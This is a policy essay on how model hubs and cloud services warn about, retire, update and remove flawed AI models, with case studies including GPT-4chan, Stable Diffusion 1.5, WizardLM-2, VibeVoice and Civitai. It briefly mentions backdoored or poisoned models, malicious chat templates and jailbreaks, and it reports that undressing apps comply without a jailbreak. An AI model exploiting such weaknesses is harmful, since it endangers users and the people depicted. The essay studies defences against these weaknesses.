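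Warnings about behaviour need more detail than an "ok" badge or a single "unsafe" label can give. For a model that an attacker can easily hijack, a useful warning would name the affected version, the test and the result, and show whether a corrected version exists. With that information, a company that builds email agents could avoid the model, while someone using it to summarise novels might reasonably keep using it.

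### Pointing to a newer version

Hugging Face lets developers direct visitors from an old model to its replacement. Each model has a "model card", a documentation page that begins with a few lines of structured information. The developer can add a "new_version" field to the old model's card with the name of the newer model's repository, and Hugging Face then displays a banner on the old page that links to the newer model. If that model has also been replaced, the banner links to the latest one in the chain, so the developer doesn't have to edit every old card after each release.

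The field is optional, and Hugging Face staff have had to encourage developers to use it. One staff member offered to add the link to another developer's model, noting that some people prefer not to have it, and the developer accepted (Aarsen, *Optional*). Another made a similar proposal for a model by the French company Mistral, which also accepted (davanstrien, *Expose metadata link to next version of the model*). A third proposal was ready but still awaited the owner's approval (victor, *Point to newer version*). Staff asked the model's owner to approve each change, even though it altered only a line of documentation.

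The banner is useful for ordinary upgrades but is a poor safety warning. It shows that a newer model exists, which is true of almost every model after a year, but not that the old one is dangerous. An engineer who pinned the old version to keep an app stable therefore has little reason to switch. The field also applies to the whole repository, so if the laboratory uploads corrected weights there, the field can't mark the earlier commit as flawed.

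Makers of derivatives must add the field to their own cards, so someone who finds a compressed copy of the laboratory's model through a search may see no sign that the laboratory has replaced the original. Hugging Face displays the pointer as a link on a web page, so a program that requests the old model by name will probably still receive it.

### Softer withdrawal in software registries

Registries for ordinary software have dealt with similar problems for years, and they put some of their warnings in the tools that install the software. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, lets a project's owner "yank" a release. Installers then skip that release when they choose a version automatically, but they still install it for anyone who requests exactly that version. The owner can give a reason, which the installer can show. Rust's package manager similarly won't normally pick a yanked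 release for a new project, but a project that has already recorded the release can keep using it.

The JavaScript registry npm has a milder option called deprecation. A package's owner attaches a message to the whole package or to particular versions, and anyone who installs an affected version sees the message in the command window. The installation still goes ahead.

A model hub could borrow both ideas. Suppose the laboratory discovers a flaw in its latest commit and doesn't have a fix. If it could yank that commit, programs that ask for the latest version would get the previous one, which would protect many new users. Programs pinned to the flawed commit would still work, but their owners would see a message explaining the problem.

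Yanking would work less well for models than for ordinary packages. A Python project often accepts a range of versions, so the installer can choose another one, which usually does the same job. Most programs that download a model request either the latest version or one particular commit. The previous version of a model may also answer differently or have worse flaws. Many repositories contain only one set of weights, so the hub would have no other version to offer.

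A message at download time is more promising, because it doesn't require a replacement. Hugging Face could show it in its Python library for downloading models, but people who use other download tools would see it only if the makers of those tools displayed it too. On a server that starts up automatically, the message might only reach a log file that no one reads. A deployer could solve this by setting its software to stop when it receives a serious warning, but the hub would have to send warnings in a standard, machine-readable format.

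### Whether people act on warnings

There is decent evidence that security labels change how people feel about models. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said that hubs with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

The survey also showed people code for loading a Keras model with the "safe mode" setting off or on. Average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 with the setting off and 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about the model running arbitrary code fell from 44 to eight. Yet the researchers had found several ways to run malicious code with safe mode on. When they reported one, Google's security team replied that it no longer treated the setting as a reliable security barrier.

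The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contacts, and they measured how comfortable people felt, not what they later downloaded. But the size of the change suggests that a false "Safe" label could do real harm, because people who trust it may skip checks they would otherwise have made.

In practice, users may be slow to move to safer versions. After Keras released version 3.9.0 with important security fixes, Digregorio and colleagues found that versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. They describe this as a hint of inertia, not rigorous proof. The outdated Gradio apps that Gu and colleagues counted fit the same pattern.

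These figures suggest that many users don't update even after a fix is published and the flaw is listed in a public database. They don't show that people ignore warnings, since many users may never have seen one, and some of the Keras downloads probably came from automated systems set up years earlier. A hub that only puts a banner on a web page should expect much the same result.

Hugging Face records downloads, so it could measure the effect of its warnings. It could check whether a model's downloads fall after the badge appears, compared with downloads of similar unflagged models over the same period. If it could also separate manual downloads from automated ones, it would learn whether visitors heed the badge and how many downloads bypass it. The same method would work for the newer-version banner.

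For most flaws in how a model behaves, a hub can reasonably warn users first and see whether they switch, since some have good reasons not to. But no user benefits from malware such as a hidden password stealer, so once a hub has confirmed that a file contains it, the hub should remove the file rather than rely on a warning that some people may miss.

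## Whether a platform can force an update

A warning leaves the user free to keep the flawed version. A stricter duty would require the hub to replace that version or make it stop working. Companies that host models on their own servers routinely do this, but a hub cannot replace or disable files that people have already downloaded.

### How cloud services retire a model

Suppose the company behind the homework helper rents its model from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft normally sets a retirement date 18 months after a finished model's launch and stops accepting new customers for it after 12 months. It names a replacement roughly 90 to 120 days before the retirement date and notifies remaining customers at least 60 days before. On the retirement date, the model stops working, and any program that calls it gets the error "410 Gone". Microsoft grants no extensions.

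If the company has a standard deployment, Microsoft switches it to the replacement automatically. The company can turn this off, but the homework helper then stops working when the old version is retired. In March 2026, for example, Microsoft retired two 2024 versions of GPT-4o for customers on its regional standard plan and moved those customers to GPT-5.1.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, never automatically switches customers of its model service, Bedrock, to another model. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* promises six months' notice before a model is withdrawn in most cases, and 45 days in others. During the notice period, new customers can't adopt the model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. After the end date, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with its provider.

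| Service | Usual notice | On the end date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, standard deployments | At least 60 days | Microsoft moves the customer to the replacement, unless the customer has opted out |
| Microsoft, reserved capacity | At least 60 days | Requests fail unless the customer has moved |
| Microsoft, preview models | At least 30 days | Microsoft forces an upgrade or, rarely, shuts the model down |
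| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | Six months or 45 days | Requests fail unless the customer has moved |

These timetables are meant for retiring old models and are far too slow for a dangerous flaw. Microsoft therefore reserves the right to retire a model early, with shortened notice, if it has security or compliance problems. OpenAI's *Deprecations* makes a similar exception to its notice periods for safety and compliance. AWS' policy mentions such an exception only for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that is covered by OpenAI's terms.

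Even a cloud company can leave derivatives of a retired model running. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune some models and retires the fine-tuned copies on a separate schedule. It moved standard customers off the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in March 2026, but fine-tuned copies of that version can run until October 2027. If the original had a backdoor, those copies might have it too. But Microsoft hosts the copies, so it could find them and switch them off.

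### Why a downloaded model stays as it is

A file of weights contains no program that checks for a newer version. The software that loads the weights could check, but it doesn't have to. Hugging Face's Python library comes closest to an update channel because it fetches the latest version by default, but it doesn't update the model for users who pin a version, work offline or have someone else's compressed copy.

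Some developers reserve the right to restrict models that users have already downloaded, but have little means of enforcing it. Google's terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, let it restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking them. Google could cut off a customer who runs Gemma on Google's servers, but it has no way to disable a copy on someone else's laptop. Merely keeping a flawed version also doesn't break the terms.

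### Licences that ask users to update

A few developers have tried to create a duty to update through the model's licence. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, included a clause in its OpenRAIL-M licence (clause 7) that required users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licences, BigScience meant the clause to make users move to a fixed version after a critical failure that could cause unforeseen harm.

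The clause didn't mention critical failures, however, so users could read it as a duty to adopt every new version at their own expense, even one of lower quality. Yannic Kilcher, the YouTuber who had made GPT-4chan, proposed OpenRAIL++-M, a version of the licence without the duty. BigCode, a project that builds models for writing software, planned to drop the duty too. A later BigCode licence, as published on ScanCode LicenseDB, still lets the developer restrict use that breaks the licence, but its clause on updates no longer includes that duty.

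Google dropped a similar requirement within weeks. When it released Gemma in February 2024, the terms required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". The programmer Simon Willison objected the same day, arguing that one of the biggest benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts (Willison, 2024). By 1 April, the *Gemma Terms of Use* said only that Google might update Gemma from time to time. Google kept that wording in its April 2026 revision, which covers the models before Gemma 4.

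A better clause would name the circumstances that trigger it. For instance, it could require users to stop using a version within 30 days of the developer publishing a notice that identifies a serious flaw and offers a fix. That would meet the objection about cost and quality, because ordinary upgrades would stay optional.

Enforcement would still be very difficult. The developer usually can't see who is running the model, let alone which version. Most popular models also have permissive licences, which don't allow for such a condition. And no court has settled whether copyright protects weights. Chae and colleagues think it probably doesn't, because copyright requires a human author. If they are right, a licence might bind only people who have agreed to it, and American courts are often reluctant to find agreement where a website merely links to its terms.

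Such a clause might be more effective against people who redistribute a model. The RAIL Initiative suggests that a developer can ask the platform to take down a derivative that breaks the licence. If a licence banned redistributing a version after a serious safety notice, the laboratory could ask the hub to remove outdated compressed copies without knowing who had downloaded them.

### Update checks and locked weights

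The makers of programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama could add a check for flawed model versions. Each time the program started, it could download a short list of versions with serious flaws and compare it with the models on the user's machine. Sending everyone the whole list would avoid telling a central server which models each person uses. If the program found a match, it could show a warning or refuse to load the model until the user confirmed.

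An update check in software such as llama.cpp would help users who haven't heard of the flaw. For example, a company whose email agent is easy to hijack would get a message on the machine where the agent runs, even if it downloaded the model a year ago. But the check would have to recognise derivatives, including compressed copies, which are different files from the original. Anyone who wanted the flawed version could also use older software or remove the check, since llama.cpp's code is public. Update checks are therefore worth building, but they depend on users' cooperation.

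A developer could keep control of a downloaded model by encrypting its weights. The file would be useless without a key, and the developer's server would send the key only to a chip that could prove it was running approved software. The key would expire after, say, a month. The developer could then retire a flawed version by no longer renewing its keys.

Locking the weights would remove most of the reasons for releasing them openly. Users couldn't freely inspect the model, fine-tune it, compress it for an old laptop or run it for long without a connection. If the developer went out of business, every copy would stop working. Locked weights might suit a company that wants to sell a model to hospitals that won't send data to outside servers. But if a hub required them of everyone, it would effectively ban ordinary open release, and the unencrypted models already in circulation would be unaffected.

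### What a forced update can break

Software built on an AI model may fail in ways that are hard to notice when a corrected version replaces that model. According to a summary of Microsoft's advice on changing models (news.baeke.info, 2026), a replacement can alter the format of its answers, write longer and more hedged summaries, or call outside tools in a different order. It can also leave out fields in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. These changes don't cause crashes or raise the error rate, so users may notice the problems before monitoring systems detect them.

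Suppose the homework helper needs every reply to contain a mark and a hint. If the new model sometimes omits the hint, pupils see an empty box and nothing unusual appears in the company's logs. A hospital that had tested the old model on its own records would have a more serious problem, because it would have to repeat the tests before it could trust the replacement. Until then, it would be using an untested model or none.

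These practitioners' warnings don't show how often updates cause serious trouble, but cloud companies take the problem seriously. Microsoft doesn't change the weights of a finished model, and it says its security patches to the surrounding software don't affect the outputs. It also tries to give standard customers about 90 days to test a replacement, although those with reserved capacity get only about 30.

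Forced updates would also let attackers reach people who already have a harmless version. Someone who stayed on the first version of the Mir2k models, for example, wouldn't have received the malicious chat templates that the attacker added later. With forced updates, every user would have received them, and an attacker who took over a popular developer's account could do enormous damage.

The risks of forcing an update depend on what it changes. Replacing a poisoned template with a clean one doesn't change the weights, so the model should otherwise behave as before. Retraining a model to resist jailbreaks may also change its answers to ordinary questions. A hub or cloud company therefore has a good case for forcing a narrow fix quickly, but it should normally give users time to test a retrained model.

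### Google Play's deadlines for developers

Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, puts pressure on developers to update their apps. In its App Security Improvement programme, Google scans each app before accepting it and keeps rescanning apps already in the store. If it finds a known weakness, it alerts the developer by email and in the Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps. The alert links to instructions for fixing the weakness and usually includes a deadline. For some flaws, developers can't publish any more updates until they fix the app.

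In 2016 Google used the programme against old versions of AdMarvel, advertising software that developers built into their apps. It began warning developers on 8 February. From 9 May, according to Google's *How to fix apps with the AdMarvel vulnerability*, it blocked any new app or update that used a version older than 2.5.4. Developers could still publish updates that used version 2.5.4 or later, so the block did not stop them from delivering the fix. Google also warned that it might remove apps that still had the flaw after the deadline.

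By February 2019 the programme had helped more than 300,000 developers fix over a million apps, including 75,000 apps in 2018, according to Google (2019). Google lists 26 campaigns with deadlines and 12 that only warned developers. Comparing the share of apps fixed in each group would help show how much the threats contributed, but Google's totals combine the two groups. The newest campaign on the list dates from February 2022.

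A model hub could adopt the same rule for flaws that a scanner can identify and a developer can easily fix. The best candidates are the apps that Gu and colleagues found running outdated versions of Gradio. As with AdMarvel, the hub could check the version number, and the owner could often fix the problem by installing a newer release. The hub could warn the owners, give them three months and then refuse any update that still used the old version.

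The rule would work less well for model weights. A large company that releases a new model every few months has a strong reason to keep its right to publish, but it might need to retrain a model to fix a flaw. Many hobbyists never intend to update their uploads, so a ban on updates would not affect them. A developer could also move to another hub. Since no developer can promise to stop every jailbreak, the hub would need a narrower test, such as requiring that a jailbreak already reported for one model not work unchanged on the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have failed such a test when FAR.AI examined the model.

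Google has also penalised apps simply for being out of date. From November 2022, developers had to keep their apps compatible with a fairly recent version of Android if they wanted users to find and install them, according to ITPro's *Google will cull out-of-date Play store apps*. Google's reason was that newer versions of Android have better privacy and security protections. A hub shouldn't copy this for models, because an old model may have no serious flaw and its replacement may be easier to misuse.

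### Apps that run on the hub's own computers

Hugging Face has much more control over the browser apps on its site, which it calls Spaces. Members of the public write the code, but the apps typically run on Hugging Face's infrastructure, so the company can stop an app for everyone at once.

The non-profit AI Forensics examined how well the site protects people from apps that "undress" them in photographs. For *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the group collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026 and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The sample contained nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 checked their output. Most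 of these used a checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which suggests that developers will use a safeguard if someone supplies it ready-made.

The researchers also prompted the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces to make a clothed woman in an AI-generated picture topless. Seven did so in response to a simple request, without a jailbreak.

To find out what visitors ask for, the team put its own image-editing Spaces on the site for a week, without presenting them as sexual. The apps recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or roughly 650, sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

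The audit has weaknesses. The language model may have misread some of the code, and its review wouldn't have detected safeguards outside the app. The researchers recorded no account details, so they can't say how many people sent the requests, and someone who got an error may have tried again in different words. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. But the figures are so lopsided that modest errors wouldn't change the conclusion. The popular apps in the sample did almost nothing to enforce Hugging Face's ban on sexual content made without explicit consent.

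Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards, according to press reports cited in the committee's letter. It also reportedly said that it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That is plausible because each Space runs its own code and may handle images differently.

If the hub can test the apps, it doesn't need to inspect every request. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a prototype, built in August, that automatically tests whether apps can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending, 83% used Gradio, which lets other programs send requests to an app. A tester can submit a picture of a clothed person and use existing software to check whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. The prototype found several Spaces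 that could undress people in pictures.

Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the method can miss sexualised pictures of people who are still dressed and doesn't cover apps that generate images of celebrities without an uploaded photograph. They don't report how often it wrongly flags an app, which a hub would need to know before suspending apps automatically. Human reviewers could check the results in the meantime, since the flagged apps are probably a small fraction of those on the site.

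Hugging Face could combine these tests with Google's approach by offering developers a ready-made filter, suspending any app that undresses people in images, and restoring it once the developer has installed the filter and the app passes a new test. A long grace period would be hard to defend because each successful request may harm someone who never agreed to use the app. The European Union's ban on AI systems that generate such images makes delay even harder to justify. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

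Suspending an app would leave any public weights it uses available for download. People with a suitable computer and some technical skill could still run the model at home. The suspension would block access for visitors who depend on a free tool in their browser.

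## How models are delisted and what happened afterwards

A hub has to delist a model to stop distributing its weights. Hubs have done this on their own initiative and under outside pressure. In several well-known cases, the developer withdrew the model instead. A legal duty on hubs would matter most where the developer doesn't act, but it could also matter after a developer withdraws a model if other people have uploaded copies.

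### From a report to a block

Anyone who wants Hugging Face to remove a model can report it from a menu on the model's page by picking a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. Visitors can read the complaint before they download the model, and the owner can respond. But a researcher who has found the trigger for a backdoor can't safely post it there, and the listed reasons don't include security flaws. People who want the model can also see the complaint and save a copy in case it is removed.

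Hugging Face also accepts private reports. After it received one about an app's image gallery, it flagged the app, and a staff member, no-mad, notified the owner in *Illegal or restricted content*. The owner could still open and edit the app, but to get it running again they had to remove the offending images or add safeguards, then reply to the comment. The same approach would suit a model with a fault its developer can fix, because the hub would stop new downloads while the developer kept access to the files.

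At first, Hugging Face staff had few rules for judging a reported model. Gorwa and Veale found that the company's first terms of service, from May 2021, contained little on moderation beyond a broad power to remove content. An August 2022 policy set guidelines for comments, but for models it only invited feedback. In June 2023 the company applied one list of restricted content to both. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Hugging Face promised in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) to help users and authors resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary".

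These rules work better for deliberate harm than for accidental flaws. Gorwa and Veale write that a reviewer can judge a model by its intended use, by how people have misused it or by what it could do. Intended use is the easiest to establish, often from the model's title and description. But hardly any developer intends a safety flaw, so the reviewer needs evidence about misuse or capabilities, which takes more time and expertise. The August 2023 list banned malware by name. It also banned content that "harms others", which could cover a model that attackers can easily hijack, but the phrase is too vague to help a reviewer decide.

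Before blocking a model, a hub can try milder restrictions, such as gating it or switching off the feature that lets visitors try it in a browser. Gorwa and Veale doubt that these achieve much, because someone who can still download the files can run them elsewhere. Hubs that ask for contact details don't usually verify them, so the request may be "friction theatre". Hubs also sometimes lift restrictions. GitHub seems to have put a popular face-swapping tool behind a login in 2018 and dropped the requirement the following year.

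An uploader who disagrees with a removal can complain to Hugging Face by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas. The company promises to review complaints and respond, but ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* notes that the company sets no deadline for doing so. In a copyright dispute, if the uploader files a valid counter-notice, the person claiming infringement has 14 US business days to take legal action.

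Appeals can work when someone has the resources to examine the claim. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, at the request of the American recording industry. After a public outcry and legal advice, it restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers in similar disputes. Gorwa and Veale counted more than forty later cases in which GitHub offered to put developers in touch with legal help. They also note that uploaders must identify themselves to file a counter-notice, which may deter anonymous ones. A duty to remove flawed models would need deadlines for appeals as well as for removals, since a wrongly accused hobbyist is unlikely to have a lawyer.

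The table compares six removals. The dates are those of the removal, not of the model's release.

| Model | Who withdrew it | How quickly | Where copies appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Proposed limits after three days, then blocked it | Not known |
| Singing Xi Jinping models, 2023 | Hugging Face, in one case after a request from an undisclosed source | Not known | Not known |
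| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway, the developer, after an outside enquiry | Eight months after researchers published the flaw | Hugging Face, under other accounts |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft, the developer | Within hours of release | Hugging Face and GitHub |
| Largest VibeVoice model, 2025 | Microsoft, the developer | About ten days after release | Hugging Face |
| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai, under pressure from payment companies | After a short notice period | Hugging Face, under generic names |

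### GPT-4chan: restrictions, then a block

Hugging Face's handling of GPT-4chan, a 2022 chatbot that produced hateful text, shows why a hub may abandon partial measures. The model's creator, Yannic Kilcher, had already used it to post more than 30,000 times on 4chan. A graduate student then entered harmless tweets into the demo on Hugging Face. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

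The chief executive first proposed restrictions that would have kept the model available to researchers. But staff concluded that no licence or gate could ensure people used it only for research. Some users disagreed with the block, and one argued that "a model is a tool". It could, for instance, help researchers build software to detect hate speech.

The company handled the dispute unusually openly. Senior executives explained their views on the model's page, Kilcher could defend his project there, and the company left the page up after blocking downloads. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a large hub could discuss every controversial model this way. They don't trace copies of GPT-4chan, so we can't tell from their study how many people the block stopped from getting the model.

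### Stable Diffusion 1.5: eight months from finding to removal

Runway, a New York company, released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. It was trained on images from LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion online images and captions. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some entries in the index linked to child sexual abuse material. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used other software to find suspected abuse images that were not already known. Child protection organisations checked many of the results.

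The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, or about one in every 1.8 million entries. *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that LAION, the non-profit behind the index, withdrew it just before the report was published. Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering the old model for download, particularly versions that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abuse images. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of the model, "We can't take that back," explaining that many people already had it on their own machines.

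The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question prompted the removal, but Runway's explanation could also be true.

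Hugging Face seems to have played no part in the decision. A representative told Harris and a co-author that the company hadn't removed the model itself, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-protection charity Thorn. Thorn also found no sign that GitHub or Civitai had made the model unavailable.

A respected research group had named the model, described the flaw and recommended that platforms stop distributing it, yet the model remained on Hugging Face, the largest hub, until its developer withdrew it. This is one of the strongest cases for a duty on hubs. Hugging Face could act on a specific report. When Thorn notified it of what looked like a copy of the LAION index on the site, the company told the uploader how to comply with its policy and later disabled access.

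Companies told the charity Thorn that they didn't know which models were affected and lacked tools for detecting abuse images at scale. Thorn suggests these are some of the reasons they don't act, and adds that hosting companies have a financial incentive to keep models available. A legal duty could change that incentive, and a shared list of affected models would help companies identify them.

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 soon replaced the original, and a community account on Hugging Face now offers one under almost the same name as Runway's repository. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* lists the owner's last update as 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway removed the original. Beside the date is an unlabelled figure of 2.36 million, which is probably the copy's downloads over a month.

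Other users made their own archives, and none needed to alter the file or hide its name. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* links to a file identical to Runway's original and explains that people may need the old model for purposes such as testing. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* warns visitors that the repository mirrors a deprecated model.

The removal also gave no warning to people who depended on the model. On Hugging Face's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, reported a "page not found" error when trying to download it. The user assumed their licence status was the problem and asked someone to reset it. Someone replied that the repository was gone and recommended the community copy, which has the same content.

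A hub could avoid this by leaving a notice at the old address with the date of removal, the reason and any safer replacement. Hugging Face set a precedent when it left GPT-4chan's page up after blocking the downloads. The error message that programs receive could include the same notice.

The versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Thorn considers the most popular for making abuse images are derivatives that hobbyists trained further on adult pornography, so removing every exact copy of the original would not remove them. Thorn wants platforms to withdraw these derivatives as well, and to offer replacements only after someone has rebuilt the models without abuse images. That would be a much bigger task than deleting one repository, because a hub would have to trace which model each one was derived from.

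### Microsoft's two withdrawals

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it within hours. The team apologised in a post on Hugging Face, saying it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft required for new models. It promised to release the models again once the test was complete.

Several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft withdrew it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had published the weights of two WizardLM-2 models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had just launched one of them on its service when Microsoft withdrew it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OctoAI then published its own toxicity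 tests.

WizardLM-2 had no known flaw when Microsoft withdrew it, but the company had not done a test. A rule that required hubs to act only on known flaws therefore wouldn't have covered the copies they hosted. A hub might reasonably have paused downloads until someone completed the test, but permanent removal would have been hard to justify unless the test found a flaw.

Microsoft released the first of its VibeVoice speech models on 25 August 2025. The models could turn a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers, and could imitate a voice from a recording. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company then found people using the tool in ways that didn't match its stated purpose. Microsoft didn't describe the misuse, though the model's documentation had ruled out imitating people without their consent.

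Microsoft deleted its largest VibeVoice model from Hugging Face and took down the code on GitHub on 4 September, according to a developer's log in PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025). The next day it reopened the GitHub page without the code. Microsoft first promised to keep the project disabled until it was confident that misuse was no longer possible. In its current notice, it no longer makes that promise and says only that it has removed the code for generating speech.

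The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft has disabled the online demo of a smaller speech generator but still links to its weights. The company may have considered that model less dangerous, or thought that users without the code would find it harder to run.

Volunteers soon made available again what Microsoft had removed. The developer who kept the log had saved the code about two days before the deletion and had also copied the models. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a later collection of the models, combines a saved copy of the largest one with restored code. According to the collection, that copy was saved on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's deletion. The collection's maker argues that the original MIT licence, which is also permissive, still applies to the weights. Users can now get the code and weights from one place, much as they could before the deletion.

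Hubs could more easily decide what to do with copies of a withdrawn model if developers gave their reason for withdrawing it in a standard form. A notice might state that the developer had missed a test, confirmed a specific flaw or stopped supporting the model. The hub could then temporarily block copies of an untested model, remove copies with a serious confirmed flaw and leave copies of an unsupported model available. Hubs would still have to check the stated reason, because a company might cite safety to get rid of an open model that competed with its paid service.

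### Civitai: outside pressure and an organised rescue

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, after payment companies had pressed it to change its content policy. Most of the models depicted female celebrities, and reporters had found people using such models to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, a figure from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site.

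Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before it deleted the models. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and the announcement sped up their work. They used software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Some users had reacted the same way when Civitai tightened its rules in 2023. According to Gorwa and Veale, one wrote on the site's forum that they had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on their favourites list.

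Using the Zurich researchers' list, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. Uploaders had given them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. The archivists had built a separate website where people could find the new copy of a deleted model by searching for its old name, its old link or a digital fingerprint of the file.

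The generic names made the models harder to moderate. Hugging Face's ban on non-consensual sexual content didn't clearly cover them, and 404 Media found no rule against recreating someone's likeness. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, which people might use for satire. To tell a satirical model from one made for pornography, a moderator would look at its title, description and sample images, which the uploaders had largely left out. But the archive's website supplied that information, and Hugging Face could have consulted it, as the reporter did.

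Moderators had much clearer evidence about other models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* (July 2025) found dozens on Hugging Face with openly pornographic file names, more than a week after 404 Media's report. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses, the company removed only some of the models. It left up a video model of an actress, and the model's description referred to a film released when she was 15. It also hadn't banned the accounts that had uploaded many of the models.

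Hugging Face said that its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and encouraged people to report it. Relying on reports leaves much of that work to outsiders. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, so it would have been sensible to check everything from those accounts after the first report.

Civitai's notice period was fair to uploaders, who might otherwise have lost their only copy, but it also helped the archivists. For a serious flaw, a hub should block downloads first and hear objections afterwards. Meanwhile, it could still let the owner retrieve the files, as Hugging Face did with the flagged app.

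Pressure from the payment companies achieved a mass removal that years of criticism had not. But it is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because these companies can threaten only hubs that depend on them and need not publish evidence or offer an appeal. Their pressure on Civitai also did not make Hugging Face refuse the same files.

### Removals on political grounds

The power to remove dangerous models can also be used to remove models whose politics someone dislikes. In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that made a synthetic voice of Chinese president Xi Jinping sing. One was named "XiJinPing_Singing", and the other's name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh.

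404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder of Hugging Face removed one of the models. He or she cited the site's ban on impersonation without consent and the licence for the model's underlying software, which prohibited political activities. Yet 404 Media found that the site still hosted similar singing models of President Biden. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, a move the company called "regrettable".

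Nobody outside Hugging Face knows who asked for the removals. The company published one partly redacted request, dated 22 August 2023, but none for the Winnie-the-Pooh model. Gorwa and Veale say the request could have come from a government, the owner of the underlying software or an ordinary user. The removals coincided with the Chinese ban, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that the company was trying to please Beijing.

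Hugging Face's stated grounds are worrying because it relied on an obscure clause in another project's licence to remove what many countries would regard as legitimate satire. It could have used the same clause against the Biden models if those models relied on the same software. GitHub handled similar requests differently in 2021. A Beijing industry association asked it to remove Xi Jinping voice models because they broke Chinese law, and many were still accessible from Europe when Gorwa and Veale checked.

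A duty to remove unsafe models could make such requests look more legitimate. Someone wanting to suppress a satirical model could report it as a source of disinformation or fraud. Hubs would be harder to manipulate if the duty covered specific, testable flaws and if they had to publish who requested each removal, with exceptions for people who might face retaliation. Hugging Face left far less of a public record here than for GPT-4chan because it also deleted the models' discussion pages.

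### Visibility, ease of access and persistence

Removing a model makes it less visible, but how much less depends on the people who copy it. People browsing Hugging Face were unlikely to come across the renamed Civitai models, though members of the archivists' Discord channel could find them easily. Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced its visibility much less, because the copies kept the familiar name.

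Delisting a model makes access harder mainly for software. Programs that requested Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's repository stopped working until someone pointed them to a copy. Changing the address might take only a minute, but an engineer has to look at the problem to do it, which a banner on a web page doesn't require. If the hub explains why the model was removed, the engineer might choose a safer one.

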